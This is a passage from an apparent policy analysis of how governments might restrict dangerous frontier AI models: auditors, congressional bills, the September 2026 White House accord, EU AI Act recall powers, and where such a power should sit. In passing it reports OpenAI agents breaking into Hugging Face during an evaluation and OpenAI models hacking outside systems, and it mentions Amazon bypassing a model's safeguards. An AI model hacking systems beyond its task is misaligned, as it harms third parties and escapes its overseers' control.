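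Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case largely on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which performed better by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled how to count training calculations, including whether to count failed attempts or the work of generating artificial training data.

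A test of ability avoids some of these problems because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how the developer trained it. But rules for companies can also cover dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, so a requirement to get approval before launch would not have applied, though a rule about how the company isolates its tests might have.

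Rules for companies do not settle who decides what to do when a particular model looks dangerous. Even if a regulator had found Anthropic's procedures excellent, it would still have had to decide whether Fable should stay online after Amazon's report. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this, since they want to reduce the role of rules for models, not eliminate it. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

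### Private auditors

Ball thinks private bodies could do much of the checking. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license several of them to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

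Private bodies could pay engineers more than the civil service does, and change their standards without waiting for Congress. If one body set pointless requirements, developers could choose another. A president would also find it harder to pressure several private organisations than one agency.

Competition could also reward the most lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. Many top-rated securities then collapsed. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards, but they depend on the government watching the auditors closely, and it would still need good testers of its own to do that.

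The protection from lawsuits would also have drawbacks. If criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might be unable to recover anything from the developer. The trade is reasonable if certification prevents attacks, but if it doesn't, the developer loses a reason to be careful and the public gains nothing.

Transformer reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have required developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also have moved CAISI from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department and put it in charge of licensing and overseeing the auditors.

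### What Congress has tried

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It combines private auditors with a government power to restrict models, and Sexton describes how it would work:

1. The government licenses auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations.
2. They check developers' safety claims and procedures.
3. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
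4. The secretary may then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even while the company is still developing it.

Under this rule, an auditor would probably have reported Amazon's bypass only after showing that it unlocked much more than other public models could already do. The bill therefore sets a higher bar for action than officials applied in June. But Sexton complains that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. He also thinks leaving the final order to the secretary slows enforcement and opens it to political influence.

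In August, the Center for American Progress described the AI Kill Switch Act as recently introduced and named it, along with the FRONTIER Act, as an early attempt to deal with some of the problems of restricting models. The AI Kill Switch Act appears to be different from Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which came a few weeks later and which newspapers also called a kill-switch bill.

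Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on 16 September to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, as Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), a conservative columnist defended Paul, who cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so the episode does not show how many senators support it.

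Other senators want to go further. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley has a safety bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on either proposal or on Kennedy's bill. By then Congress had almost no chance of acting before November's midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

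### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House turned to promises from the companies instead. On 29 September the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release.
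2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all of these reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways and to meet regularly to set common standards. In substance, these promises are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, because they concern how a company works rather than whether it may release a model. But the accord created no new legal requirements. The president called it morally binding, and Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

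The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The same day's news showed why outside checks matter. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. If that is right, the company's staff did their job and its leaders overruled them. An independent board committee could help with this problem, provided its members were willing to oppose the chief executive. In November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their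 promises, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

Five days after the signing, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes a team of four that will coordinate the government's work on AI. By early November the White House said the president had formally established the force.

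In June, nobody in the government was obviously in charge of dealing with Anthropic. The Force could help by giving companies someone to contact. It coordinates agencies, but does not appear to have gained any legal power over models. Clayton's leadership also moves decisions further towards the intelligence agencies, which he oversees and which include the NSA. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he knows how a regulator works, but he would still rely on others to test the models.

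### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union has already done what most American reformers want and put the authority in a statute. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They do not need approval before release. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them, and the law gives the Commission increasingly strong powers:

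1. It can demand documents and other information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and require access to the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by raising an alert.
3. It can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and can make the developer's own promises binding.
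4. It can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or recalled a model since August 2026. It may have used its milder powers without telling the public, because a request for documents can stay confidential.

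Four months is too short to judge whether the system works, but the system does show that a government can have the legal power to remove a model without requiring every developer to get approval first. If the Commission had received a report like Amazon's, it would normally have evaluated the bypass before ordering a recall, and Anthropic could have replied and then gone to court. The weakness is that the usual sequence of requests and evaluations could take much too long if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals.

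The AI Office also has conflicts of interest. It is part of the European Commission, which wants European AI companies to succeed and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The Office could be lenient with American companies to avoid a trade dispute, or stricter with them to help European competitors. Putting a power in statute makes such decisions easier to challenge, but does not prevent them.

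### Where could the power sit?

EO 14409 does not put a single agency in charge. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists five offices that share the work on the classified benchmark and early access to models. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, but no single official is accountable for the whole process. Each institution that could be given a power to restrict models has a serious drawback.

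| Home | Expertise | Independence | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI's testers, and staff who run export controls | Low: the president can dismiss the secretary | Its job is to promote American business |
| NSA | Excellent on hacking, with access to intelligence | Low, and outsiders cannot check its work | It wants the models for its own use |
| White House | Few testers, but it can bring agencies together | None from the president | Politics, and a wish to favour allies |
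| Energy | Laboratories with cleared scientists and supercomputers | Low: the president can dismiss the secretary | It works with AI companies on its own projects |
| New agency | None until it hires, unless it takes over CAISI | Somewhat better at first | Few at first, but the industry may capture it |

Commerce is the easiest choice because it already has the testers and the people who can issue orders. Sexton adds that CAISI could get classified information more easily than a private auditor could. But the department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write CAISI into law, calls for a study of moving it out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce.

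The War Department would be a poor choice as a neutral judge of Anthropic's models while it is still fighting the company in court. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy but few people who could test a model.

The Energy Department has more relevant expertise. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, employ scientists with security clearances and run some of the world's fastest computers. The laboratories would be especially useful for testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. But the department is a partner of the companies it would judge. In December 2025 its leaders met 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, to plan the Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into government science (Long, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*, 2025).

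The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both jobs honestly, and in 1974 Congress split it in two. The regulating half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and much of the promoting half later went into the Energy Department. Giving the department power over AI models while it builds its own programmes with their developers would recreate that conflict of interest.

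A new agency could avoid that conflict, but it would take years to build. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term would not stop a president who disliked the agency's findings from firing its head.

Separating the people who test a model from the people who decide whether to restrict it probably matters more than choosing the perfect department. CAISI could test the model and record its findings before the commerce secretary decided, and a judge could decide whether to extend the order. Each could make mistakes, but a president who wanted to punish a company would then have to get past a written test result and a court. If the NSA, the White House or a single new agency did both the testing and the deciding, disagreements between testers and decision-makers could go unrecorded.

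### What the disagreement comes down to

A simple calculation helps to show where these camps disagree. Suppose Congress is deciding whether to require approval for every frontier model. Let *p* be the amount by which approval lowers the chance that a new model leads to a severe attack, *H* the damage from such an attack, and *D* the cost of the extra delay. Let *q* be the amount by which the new law raises the chance that officials misuse their power over the model, compared with today, and *A* the damage from such misuse. Approval is then worth having if:

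*p* × *H* > *D* + *q* × *A*

Suppose a severe attack would cost $100 billion, misuse $5 billion and the delay $500 million. If the law raises the chance of misuse by 10 percentage points, approval must lower the chance of an attack by more than 1 point to be worthwhile. If it raises the chance of misuse by 50 points, approval must lower the chance of an attack by more than 3 points.

Someone who thinks any given model has a 0.1% chance of causing such an attack will reject an approval requirement on either assumption, because it could remove at most that 0.1%, while someone who puts the chance at 10% may accept it on both. Sexton, who favours requiring approval, concedes that catastrophic harm was "still theoretical" when he wrote in August, though he thinks dangerous hacking abilities were already real. Tests can narrow this disagreement but not end it, because the chance of an attack also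 depends on what criminals do and how well their victims defend themselves.

The camps also differ over whom they trust. Cato and the Center for American Progress both fear that a president could use safety as an excuse to punish a company. Bannon's allies are more suspicious of Silicon Valley and would rather have the government check the companies than let them check themselves. A person can reasonably distrust both the president and the companies, and events in 2026 gave some reason to. Someone who does could sensibly want outside testers, courts and publication, so that neither the president nor a chief executive decides alone.

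The hardest disagreement is over whether formal rules limit officials' power or invite them to use more of it. In the calculation, *q* is positive if the rules make misuse more likely and negative if they make it less likely. Sacks feared in May that even a voluntary review would become a licensing system, which would make *q* positive. Cato's complaint about the informal system suggests that a well-written law could make it negative. With the numbers above, a law that lowered the chance of misuse by 10 points would save $500 million on average, which equals the cost of the delay, so requiring approval would break even without preventing any attacks.

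The history of drug regulation partly supports both sides. The 1938 law gave the FDA only the power to object to new drugs. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress made companies wait for the agency's approval and prove that their drugs worked. A limited power grew into a much larger one, as opponents of licensing would expect, but this took 24 years and a public vote in Congress. By contrast, in June 2026 the Commerce Department went from no restriction to a worldwide shutdown in one afternoon, without a new law.
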